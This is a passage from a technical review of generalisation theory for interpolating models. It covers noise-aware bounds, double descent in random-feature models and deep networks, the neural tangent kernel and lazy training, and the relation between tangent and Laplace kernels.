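where w* is the true weight vector and σ² is the noise variance. When the first term is small by comparison, substituting this for B gives a bound of about σ², which is the Bayes risk. If n is 10,000 and E‖x‖² is 100, for example, noise of variance 0.5 requires a squared norm of about 50, and the bound is 50 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.5. Doubling the noise variance doubles both.

A capacity term can track the noise level, at least for this problem, because fitting more noise requires a larger norm. The bound's leading constant also has to be almost exactly 1. An earlier bound of the same form, which Zhou and colleagues discuss, had a factor of 200,000·log³(n).

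Koehler and colleagues' result does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem. Koehler and colleagues explain that the theorem rules out only bounds that do not use the fact that the training error is zero. Their assumption of Gaussian inputs also excludes the finite list in Bartlett and Long's proof.

It is less clear that this approach explains the 2018 kernel machines. For Gaussian and Laplace kernels K(x, x) = 1, so the corresponding bound would be about ‖f‖²/n. The 2018 theorem implies that this diverges for the Gaussian kernel in low dimensions. The linear result also requires the inputs to vary by similar small amounts in far more than n directions, but the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink almost exponentially in low dimensions. High-dimensional data might come closer to meeting this condition, but the result also assumes Gaussian features, and a kernel's features are not Gaussian.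 Koehler and colleagues expected their bound to extend to other distributions but had not proved it, and they regarded deep networks as an open challenge.

### Newer bounds for models that interpolate

Some later guarantees for interpolating models avoid the difficulty by assuming that the labels contain no noise. In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) prove that when a "teacher" model generates the labels, a randomly chosen interpolating model has exactly zero error on new data once the number of examples passes a threshold. Noise in the labels would make zero error impossible.

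Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report informative error bounds for 30 ImageNet networks, including a bound of 30 per cent for a network with a validation error of 20 per cent. Apart from the training error, every term they compute depends only on how the data are spread over regions of the input space. A lookup table that is right on the training images and wrong on all others would therefore get the same bound as an excellent network with zero training error. The theorem doesn't restrict how the model depends on the data, so it also covers the lookup table, for which an informative bound would be false. The result therefore can't be correct as stated.

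Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, come closer to what Belkin asked for. Their training procedure picks a network's weights at random, with a preference for low training error whose strength is a number β. At β = 0 the procedure ignores the data, and at large β it fits almost any labels. If a network picked this way has zero training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error is at most

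2(A + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where A is the area under the curve of average training error against β, from zero up to the value used. True labels are easier to fit than random ones, so the training error falls sooner as β rises and the area is smaller. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an area of 100 gives a bound of 11 per cent and an area of 500 gives 51 per cent. Two networks that both fit their labels perfectly can therefore have very different bounds.

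On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the values Maurer and colleagues computed were close to the test error for true labels and stayed above it for random labels. These values are not strict guarantees, because exact sampling of the weights is not feasible for real networks. The researchers approximated the sampling with a noisy form of gradient descent, then applied a heuristic correction based on the known error rate on random labels. The formula is also too loose for very noisy data. When the training error is zero, its derivation makes the bound loose by a factor of at least 2, but by Belkin's argument this factor can be at most 1.25 when 40 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong.

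## Why can a larger model that already fits the data exactly predict better?

Capacity bounds get weaker as the class of models grows, so they give no reason to enlarge a model that already fits its training data exactly. In practice, enlarging it often improves its predictions. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, 2019), first posted in December 2018, measured test error for models ranging from far too small to fit the data to far larger than an exact fit requires. It reported the same pattern for random-feature models, neural networks and decision trees.

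As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, following the classical U-shaped curve. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Past the threshold it falls again, typically below the lowest point of the U. This pattern is called double descent.

### Random Fourier features

The clearest case is the two-layer network with random first-layer weights, whose size the experimenter can set freely and which approaches a Gaussian kernel machine as it grows. It therefore puts the kernel machines of the 2018 paper at the far end of a curve that starts with small, classical models. The model has N "random Fourier features", and fitting it to n training examples works as follows:

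1. Draw N random vectors v₁, …, v_N, with every entry normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. Each vector defines a wave across the input space, exp(i⟨vₖ, x⟩), where i is the square root of −1 and ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the inner product of vₖ and x.
2. Describe each input x by the values of the N waves at x.
3. Predict with a weighted sum of the waves, h(x) = Σₖ aₖ exp(i⟨vₖ, x⟩), and choose the coefficients aₖ that minimise the squared error on the training data.
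4. If several sets of coefficients do equally well, take the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of |aₖ|².

When N is less than n, there are usually too few coefficients to match every label, so step 4 has no effect. When N equals n, there is normally one exact fit. When N is greater than n, there are infinitely many exact fits, and step 4 selects one.

The waves define a measure of similarity between two inputs x and z. It is the average, over the N waves, of each wave's value at x times the complex conjugate of its value at z, which equals (1/N) Σₖ exp(i⟨vₖ, x − z⟩). As N grows, this average approaches exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), the Gaussian kernel. For two inputs a distance σ apart, the Gaussian kernel equals 0.607, and the real part of the average typically differs from this by about 0.045 with 100 waves and by 0.0045 with 10,000. The smallest-norm fit is a kernel machine that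 uses this average as its kernel, so as N grows it approaches the minimum-norm interpolant of the Gaussian kernel.

### The curve on MNIST

Belkin and colleagues trained this model on 10,000 MNIST digits with σ = 5, giving each of the ten classes its own coefficients. For small N, test error followed the U shape. At N = 10,000, where the fit first became exact, the classifier had no predictive ability. Adding more features improved its accuracy greatly, until it was better than the best model with fewer than 10,000 features. The kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many features, was more accurate than any of the finite models.

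The norm of the coefficients also rose to a peak at N = n and then fell. The researchers found similar error curves with 10,000 training examples each from CIFAR-10, SVHN, TIMIT and 20 Newsgroups. They plotted single runs because repeated runs gave almost the same results.

The peak doesn't require label noise. In a noiseless simulation with 256 training examples, where each label was a sum of waves, it appeared at N = 256. Waves missing from the model still contribute to the labels, and near the threshold the model has to reproduce that contribution exactly with the waves it has, even if they are poorly suited to it.

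### Why the smallest norm can only shrink

Belkin and colleagues propose that a larger model can predict better because it has more exact fits to choose from. Adding features to a model preserves every exact fit it already had, since the new coefficients can be set to zero. The smallest norm among the exact fits therefore cannot increase, and it usually decreases.

Suppose a linear model is fitted to a single training example with label 1, and the correct label for a new input is also 1. The first feature is 0.1 at the training input and 0.5 at the new one. To fit the training label exactly, the model needs a coefficient of 10, so it predicts 5 at the new input. Now add a second feature that is 0.7 at both inputs. The smallest-norm exact fit has coefficients 0.2 and 1.4, and it predicts 1.08 at the new input.

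| Model | Value at training input | Squared norm | Prediction at new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, exact fit | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| One feature, ridge with λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Two features, smallest exact fit | 1 | 2 | 1.08 |

At the threshold, the model has to use all its features, including those that barely respond to the training data, and this takes very large coefficients. With more features, the model can rely on the ones that respond strongly.

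The middle row illustrates the 2018 distinction between regularisation and inductive bias. Ridge also removes the huge coefficient, but it gives up the exact fit, which the extra feature preserves. So the second fall in error in double descent needs no regularisation in the 2018 sense. But regularisation can flatten the peak, which Belkin and colleagues give as one reason people had rarely noticed it. Another is that random features were invented as a substitute for kernel machines that needs less computation. They save computation only when N is much smaller than n, so people had little reason to try N near n.

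The argument proves that the norm falls, but it doesn't prove that predictions improve. In his 2021 review, Belkin makes the second step conditional on the norm being the "right" inductive bias for the problem. The 2019 paper has a theorem for noise-free labels. Suppose a function h* in the Gaussian kernel's space generates the labels, and the n inputs are spread evenly over a cube in d dimensions. With high probability, every exact fit h in that space then differs from h* by less than

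A·exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

everywhere in the cube, where A and B are positive constants. A smaller norm gives a better guarantee, and since h* is itself an exact fit, the minimum-norm interpolant has a norm no larger than that of h*.

This supports the mechanism only in easy cases, where the labels have no noise and the dimension is low. With noisy labels, h* no longer fits the data, and the 2018 theorem showed that the norm of any exact fit can grow almost exponentially in low dimensions. In high dimensions, the exponent 1/d weakens the guarantee, as it weakened that theorem. For real data, the evidence for the second step is that test error and norm fell together in the experiments.

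### Fully connected networks

Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, in which training adjusts both layers. They used 4,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of hidden units. Test error peaked at about 50 hidden units, where the number of parameters was close to the number of examples times the number of classes (40,000), and fell again in larger networks. A two-class task with downsampled CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs gave a similar curve.

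The training procedure was not the same on both sides of the peak:

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Copied from the next smaller trained network, with random values for the new units | Random |
| Step size | Cut by 10 per cent every 500 epochs | Constant |
| End of training | Zero classification error or 6,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs |

The researchers copied weights from smaller networks into larger ones because small networks often get stuck in training, and a larger network that starts from random weights may then fit the training data worse than a smaller one. But they stopped copying exactly where the second descent was supposed to begin, so this change could have caused the descent. They repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size. The results varied much more between runs, but the double descent was still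 visible, which rules out the copied weights as the sole cause. The paper doesn't mention a similar check on step size or stopping time.

These networks also have no rule for choosing the exact fit with the smallest norm. The paper relies on a conjecture that SGD favours exact fits with small norms in networks too, and cites substantial experimental evidence and some theory for it.

Their rule for locating the peak doesn't carry over well to deep networks. For ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, it gives a threshold of a billion parameters, and they concluded that the U-shaped curve was the better guide to many ImageNet networks. But by 2016 Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had fitted 95 per cent of random ImageNet labels, and according to Belkin even the largest networks then had fewer than a billion parameters. The rule is based on the number of equations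 in an exact squared-error fit, and a network can get the class right without fitting exactly.

### Deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in convolutional networks, in residual networks (deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and in transformers trained to translate. To locate the peak, they replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost zero error. The peak appeared when this number was close to the number of examples actually used for training.

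Effective complexity depends on how long training lasts, so the same reasoning predicts a peak in test error during training. The researchers found one in large networks trained on noisy labels, whose test error fell, rose and fell again. Effective complexity also depends on the labels. Adding label noise or altered copies of the images makes the data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. Adding more data did too, so it could make predictions worse. For translation models of certain sizes, test loss was worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, because the larger dataset had moved the peak to their size.

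Label noise raised the peaks in test error. Without added noise, residual networks still showed a peak near the interpolation threshold on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. Stopping training when test error was lowest usually removed the peak, with one known exception. Nakkiran and colleagues suspected that deep networks share the mechanism of linear models, but they left the question open.

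These conditions limit how often the peak matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of early stopping.

The peak was also known earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment in which Vallet and colleagues trained smallest-norm linear classifiers and varied the number of examples instead of the number of features. Opper and colleagues derived the peak mathematically in 1990, and Robert Duin plotted similar curves for real data in 2000. Some of this work also suggested that the peak depends on the training objective, since linear support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the largest margin, improved steadily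 with no peak. Loog and colleagues credit the 2019 paper with going well beyond smallest-norm linear models, to networks and forests.

### Two ways of adding parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the non-neural curves don't contradict the classical picture, because "size" means different things on the two sides of the peak.

The decision-tree experiment is the clearest example. A tree predicts by sorting inputs into leaves and averaging the training labels in each leaf. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted the training data. It couldn't usefully grow further, so they averaged more and more fully grown trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve and adding trees only reduced the error, so neither produced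 double descent. They could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees earlier.

For random Fourier features, the switch is implicit. The researchers prove that when the number of features N exceeds the number of training examples n, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step compresses the N features into n combinations without using the labels, and the second fits n coefficients to those combinations by ordinary least squares. Past the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and additional features only improve the combinations. When the researchers controlled the number of features and the number of fitted coefficients separately, they could again move the peak, and by alternating which one they increased, they produced several peaks. Some models showed a second descent without fitting their training data exactly.

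They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights sᵢ(x)², averaged over a set of inputs. For k nearest neighbours it is n/k. For ordinary least squares with fewer features than examples, measured at the training inputs, it equals the number of features. In the one-example model above, the effective number at the new input is 5² = 25 with one feature and 1.08² ≈ 1.17 with two, so it falls as the raw count rises. In the 2019 experiments, the effective number at test inputs stopped rising at the switch. Test error plotted against the effective number was U-shaped again.

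Part of this result nearly follows from the definition of the effective count. If the weights are fixed and the labels have noise variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The effective count is therefore proportional to the average variance, and for that reason alone a high count tends to come with high error. But the count leaves out bias, so it is still informative that both halves of the double descent curve fall on U-shaped curves.

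The criticism also does not overturn the original observation. Someone with 10,000 digits and 10,000 random features will still predict better after adding features, and the random-feature experiment used the same fitting rule at every N. Curth and colleagues refute the idea that the threshold itself starts a second descent, but they also conclude that along the second axis bigger is better, or at least no worse. Their account and the smallest-norm account are largely compatible, because smaller coefficients usually mean that a prediction depends less on the noise in any one label.

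The earlier work on effective parameter counts left out deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied these counts to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions when complexity is measured on unseen examples.

### Do older theories already explain it?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that exact fits and double descent never required a new theory of generalisation. His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows steeply with the power of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but on simple data it uses mostly the low powers and gives a sensible curve. He calls this preference for low powers a soft inductive bias, because it favours some functions over others without ruling any out.

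The theory he has in mind assigns every possible function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A large class does not weaken the bound if the chosen function has a large weight. If functions with short descriptions get more weight, the bound depends on how far a trained model can be compressed, regardless of how many parameters it has. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent.

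That works when the labels are mostly clean. A function that reproduces random label errors can't have a short description, because the description has to record those errors. If 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, ln(1/P(h)) must on average be at least 0.325n for any exact fit, whatever prior one chose beforehand. The bound is then about 40 per cent or more, although the Bayes risk is 10 per cent. With 20 per cent wrong labels, it reaches 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing. A sharper version for functions with zero training error gives at least 28 and 39 per cent, respectively. So the older theory can give an informative guarantee for a model that has fitted noise, though the bounds based on class size can't. But it can't explain why some interpolating models come close to the Bayes risk.

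Wilson's explanation for the second descent in networks doesn't depend on a norm. As a network grows, a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data are "flat", meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the training error. Flat solutions are easier to compress and tend to predict better, and training is more likely to reach one when they are common. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks predicted about as well as ones trained with SGD, which suggests that the optimiser isn't the main source of the bias towards solutions that predict well.

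Wilson's measure of flatness, effective dimensionality, counts the directions in which the training loss curves sharply. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) found that this measure tracked test performance closely among networks and linear models with almost zero training loss. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression effective dimensionality does not fall once the parameters outnumber the examples, so it can't cause the second descent there. Wilson accepts that researchers are only beginning to understand why larger networks have a stronger bias of this kind.

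### Is a small norm a form of simplicity?

Belkin and colleagues describe choosing the smoothest exact fit as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that agrees with the evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, think this label hides a gap in the argument. In the classical theory, "simple" describes a class of functions, and a theorem connects the simplicity of the class to a small generalisation gap, whatever the data distribution. In the newer accounts, it describes a single function with a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, so they think the newer accounts rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem.

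They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one describes it. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension. Norms also depend on how the inputs are represented, as in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiment with wavelet filters. A small norm can be an advantage only if the kernel suits the task, and we can't identify such a kernel from the norm alone.

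Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds based on norms or compression do not supply the missing theorem. In their view, norm-based bounds apply to the class of all functions below a certain norm rather than to a single function, and they are usually uninformative for exact fits. Compression bounds do apply to single functions, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data.

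Koehler and colleagues' result for linear regression is a harder case for Sterkenburg and colleagues, because there a small norm and an exact fit together do guarantee an error close to the Bayes risk. But that result also depends on assumptions about the data. This fits one remedy Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, which is to give up on a general principle and justify the preference separately for each kind of task. Another is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, but Sterkenburg and colleagues endorse neither remedy.

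Their criticism seems right about the general claim but does little to weaken the experimental evidence. Adding features provably can't raise the smallest norm, and in experiments on several datasets, test error fell along with the norm. Whether test error will also fall on a new dataset depends on whether the kernel's measure of smoothness matches the way the labels vary, which can't be determined from Occam's razor.

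### What remains of the bias–variance trade-off

Double descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition, but it contradicts the separate claim that variance keeps growing with model size. In the one-example model, label noise of variance σ² gives the prediction at the new input a variance of 25σ² with one feature and 1.17σ² with two.

Neal split the variance of neural networks into the parts due to the random starting weights and the choice of training sample. The starting weights contributed substantially in networks too small to fit the data, but their contribution shrank steadily with width in larger ones. Total variance was much lower in these larger networks, and most of it came from the sample.

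If variance causes the peak, averaging the predictions of many networks should reduce it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested this with convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, after replacing 20 per cent of the labels with random ones. They measured cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. For single networks, this loss peaked near the interpolation threshold. They also used a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the networks that are plausible given the data. They ran it eight times at each width and averaged the predicted probabilities. The averaged predictions had no pronounced peak in loss.

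With entirely random labels, the single networks had an average loss of 8.66 at one width near the threshold. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.30, the same as giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent, which is the best possible prediction for such labels. Averaging may not explain all of this improvement, because the noisy procedure also penalised large weights and may have fitted the labels less closely. Averaging networks trained with ordinary SGD gave less clear results. With 20 per cent noise, averaging at least 32 networks removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak. With random labels, the loss still rose between two such widths after averaging 16 networks.

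## When is a wide neural network mathematically a kernel machine?

A random-feature network approaches a Gaussian kernel machine as it grows, but its first layer never changes during training. In June 2018, four months after Belkin and colleagues posted their kernel experiments, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler extended the connection to networks that train every layer. They proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, training it by gradient descent becomes equivalent to training a kernel machine with a particular fixed kernel.

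### The neural tangent kernel

The gradient ∇f(w, x) lists, for every weight in a network, how fast the output at input x changes as that weight increases. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, z) = ⟨∇f(w, x), ∇f(w, z)⟩.

Two inputs are similar in this sense if the small weight changes that raise the output at one also raise it at the other.

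This similarity governs training. With half the squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(w, xᵢ). To a first approximation, the output at any input x then changes by

η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ),

which is exactly the update rule of a kernel machine. This holds for any differentiable model. The difference is that a kernel machine uses the same K at every step. A network's gradients depend on its weights, so its tangent kernel starts out random and changes as the network trains.

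Jacot and colleagues showed that both complications disappear in the limit of infinite width. The kernel at the random starting weights converges to a non-random function of the two inputs that depends only on the network's design and the spread of its initial weights. It then stays the same throughout training. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies), but they expected the result to hold without this assumption and used ReLU units in their experiments. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), other researchers have derived similar results for other architectures.

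### Why a wide network is nearly linear in its weights

Close to the starting weights w₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨w − w₀, ∇f(w₀, x)⟩.

If this approximation were exact, the gradient would be the same at all weights and the tangent kernel would never change. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but generally not in the input x, so the model can still fit complicated functions. Within a distance R of w₀, the approximation error is at most R²/2 times the largest norm, over that region, of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights.

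Belkin explains why the Hessian shrinks, using a two-layer network with a single number x as its input:

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ α(wᵢx).

Here m is the width, α is the activation function, each vᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1, and training changes only the weights wᵢ.

1. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ x α′(wᵢx)/√m, which is of order 1/√m. The gradient has m such entries. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it stays of order 1 at any width.
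2. Each weight appears in its own term of the sum, so all second derivatives involving two different weights are zero. The Hessian has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, of the form vᵢ x² α″(wᵢx)/√m.
3. The size of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, however many entries there are. The size of the Hessian is therefore of order 1/√m.

Suppose that x = 1, α′ is about 1 at every unit, α″ is at most 1 in absolute value, and training has to change the output by 1. With 100 units, moving each weight by 0.1 is enough, and the straight-line approximation is off by at most 0.05. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only 0.01 and the error is at most 0.005. The argument is longer for deep networks because their Hessian is not diagonal, but Belkin reports the same 1/√m rate, where m is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

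### What an infinitely wide network predicts

With a constant tangent kernel and squared error, the network follows the same path as a kernel machine. Jacot and colleagues give its final prediction as

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y₀],

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K is the kernel matrix, f₀ is the network's function before training, and y₀ lists the values of f₀ at the training inputs. The first term is the minimum-norm interpolant for the tangent kernel. The term in brackets is left over from the random starting function. It is zero at every training input but usually not elsewhere, so two infinitely wide networks with different starting weights fit the data equally well and still disagree between the training points.

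A single wide network is therefore a minimum-norm interpolant plus a random function. The random part averages to zero over many random initializations, and it can also be removed before training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) paired each hidden unit with a copy that had the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight, so the network's output started at zero for every input.

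Jacot and colleagues tested how quickly real networks approach the limit. Over 200 training steps, the tangent kernel of a four-layer network grew noticeably with 500 units per layer but hardly changed with 10,000. On a problem with four training points, even networks of width 50 made predictions whose distribution roughly matched the theory. In another test, on 512 MNIST digits, the labels differed from the network's initial output along a single eigenvector of the tangent kernel. In theory, the outputs should then move towards the labels in a straight line, and they came closer to doing so as width increased from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. These tasks were much easier than those networks are usually trained for, so the results are weak evidence of how wide a practical network would have to be.

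### Lazy training

Chizat and colleagues argued that the cause of this behaviour is the scale of the output more than the number of weights. They call training "lazy" when a model stays close to its straight-line approximation until training ends. For squared error, a sufficient condition is that

(distance from initial output to labels) × (size of second derivative) / (size of first derivative)²

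is much smaller than 1. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by a constant c multiplies both derivatives by c, so the whole expression falls in proportion to 1/c. Almost any differentiable model therefore becomes a kernel machine if its output is scaled up enough.

A model with one weight is enough to show this. Let f(w, x) = c(wˣ − 1), with w = 1 at the start, so the initial output is zero for every x. We train it on the single input x = 1 and look at its prediction for x = 2. At w = 1 the derivative with respect to w is cx, so the tangent kernel for inputs x and z is c²xz, and the corresponding kernel machine predicts twice the training label for x = 2.

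| Model | Final w, label 1 | Prediction at x = 2, label 1 | Prediction at x = 2, label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| c = 100 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 4.04 |
| Kernel machine | – | 2 | 4 |

With c = 100, a tiny change in w fits the label, and the curve wˣ is almost straight over that range. With c = 1, w has to change enough for the curvature to matter.

In a two-layer network, the factor in front of the sum plays the same role. If Belkin's example had 1/m there instead of 1/√m, the gradient would shrink as the network grew. To change the output by 1, each weight would have to move by about 1 at any width, and the bound on the approximation error would stay at 0.5. This scaling gives a different infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, in which the hidden units keep moving and the tangent kernel keeps changing. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on data generated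 by a network with three hidden units and 100 input dimensions. As they widened the trained network, test error stayed fairly close to zero with 1/m but became high with 1/√m.

Belkin describes the linearity as an emergent property of large systems, not a result of scaling the output. He points out that with the factor 1/√m, the output and its gradient are of order 1 at every width. This is compatible with Chizat and colleagues' mathematics, in which large width produces linearity under one scaling and not under another. Chizat and colleagues also accept that the scaling can't be chosen entirely freely. In networks with more than two layers, the usual random starting weights need something like the 1/√m scaling, because otherwise the first gradients explode or vanish. They therefore don't dispute that very wide standard networks are lazy, but they doubt that the networks that perform well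 in practice are near that limit, partly because convolutional networks lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained lazily.

### Nonlinear outputs, narrow layers and cross-entropy

Width also fails to produce linearity if the network ends in a nonlinear function. Suppose that the final output is φ(f), where f is a wide network and φ is a smooth curved function, such as one that turns a score into a probability. The Hessian of φ(f) is

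φ′(f) · (Hessian of f) + φ″(f) · ∇f ∇fᵀ.

The first term shrinks like 1/√m. The second contains only the gradient of f, which stays of order 1, so the tangent kernel changes during training even at infinite width.

According to Belkin, a single narrow layer has the same effect, even if its units are linear, as long as a later layer is nonlinear. For example, if a hidden layer has just one unit, the layers after it compute a nonlinear function φ of a single number f, the output of the wide layers before it. The network therefore has the form φ(f) again.

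The loss function matters because the straight-line approximation holds only within a limited distance of the starting weights, so an exact fit has to exist within that distance. With squared error, a wide enough network always has one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no minimum at any finite output. For a correctly classified example in a two-class problem, the loss is about 0.007 at a score of 5 and 0.00005 at a score of 10, and it keeps falling as the score grows. Long enough training can therefore move the weights of a network of any given width out of the region where the approximation is good. Jacot and colleagues' theorem has a matching condition that the total training signal over time stays bounded. Squared error satisfies this condition, but with cross-entropy and a fixed kernel, the scores can grow without limit only if that total does too.

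The theorem therefore covers early training with cross-entropy in a sufficiently wide network, but not training to the end. Belkin regards the constancy of the tangent kernel as strong support for the 2018 paper's argument that understanding kernels is a key to understanding deep learning. But he says it is not yet settled whether kernels can fully explain why networks predict well.

### The tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel

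Two years later, researchers found that the tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network is closely related to the Laplace kernel from the 2018 experiments. The connection comes from the kink in the ReLU function. A ReLU unit passes on a gradient only when it is active, meaning that its weighted input is positive. If the angle between two inputs is θ radians, a unit with random weights is active for exactly one of them with probability θ/π. For nearby inputs, the similarity between the network's gradients therefore falls in proportion to the angle.

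Each kernel equals 1 when its two inputs are identical, and the table shows how far it falls below 1 for different inputs of length 1. The first row is for a two-layer network with bias terms (trainable constants added to each unit's input), and the other kernels have width 1.

| Kernel | Loss of similarity at θ = 0.02 | At θ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, ReLU | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 2 |
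| Laplace | 0.0198 | 0.0100 | 2 |
| Gaussian | 0.00020 | 0.00005 | 4 |

The tangent and Laplace kernels both have a sharp peak at θ = 0, so halving a small angle roughly halves the drop in the kernel's value from its peak. The Gaussian kernel has a rounded peak, so halving the angle cuts the drop to about a quarter.

*On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) proves this resemblance for input vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere. On the sphere, the Laplace, Gaussian and two-layer tangent kernels have the same eigenfunctions, which are wave patterns called spherical harmonics, each with a frequency k. The kernels differ only in their eigenvalues. In d input dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace and tangent kernels both fall like k⁻ᵈ at high frequencies, while the Gaussian's fall exponentially. The Laplace and tangent kernels therefore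 have the same function space. This result requires the network to have bias terms, because without them the tangent kernel has eigenvalues of zero at odd frequencies from 3 upwards and can't represent those patterns.

For deeper networks, Geifman and colleagues proved only that the tangent kernel's space contains the Laplace kernel's. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, completed the proof that the two spaces are the same for any number of layers. They wrote each kernel as a power series in u = cos θ and compared how fast the coefficients fall, which depends on how each function behaves where it stops being smooth. For the Laplace kernel, this is the sharp point at u = 1, and the coefficients fall like n^(−3/2). The tangent kernel's coefficients fall at least as fast. Subtracting the tangent kernel from a large enough multiple of the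 Laplace kernel therefore gives another kernel, so the Laplace kernel's space contains every function in the tangent kernel's space.

Two kernels can have the same function space and still produce different interpolants from the same data. Having the same function space means that a function with a finite norm under one kernel has a finite norm under the other, and that the two norms differ by at most a constant factor. That factor can be large, and the interpolant with the smallest norm under one kernel is generally not the one with the smallest norm under the other.

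### How closely their predictions agree

*An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, a 2022 thesis, fitted synthetic data with a tangent kernel, then adjusted the width of a Laplace or Gaussian kernel until its predictions matched the tangent kernel's as closely as possible. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of predictions on test inputs, for the tangent kernel of a three-layer network.

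| Data | Inputs on a circle? | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, no noise | Yes | 0.9998 | 0.951 |
| Curve, noisy | Yes | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Ackley function, no noise | No | 0.941 | 0.956 |
| Franke function, no noise | No | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| Non-polynomial function, no noise | No | 0.376 | 0.426 |

On the circle, where the theorem applies, the Laplace kernel reproduced the tangent kernel's predictions almost perfectly. In the plane it matched them no better than the Gaussian kernel did, and on one function both matched them poorly. The Laplace kernel's advantage on the circle disappeared with noisy data. The models for noisy data included a noise term that works like ridge regularisation, so they no longer had to fit every label exactly. The choice between the pointed Laplace kernel and the rounded Gaussian seems to matter most for models that interpolate. The reported correlations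 between the kernels' predictions somewhat overstate the agreement, because the kernel width was chosen by comparing predictions on the test inputs.

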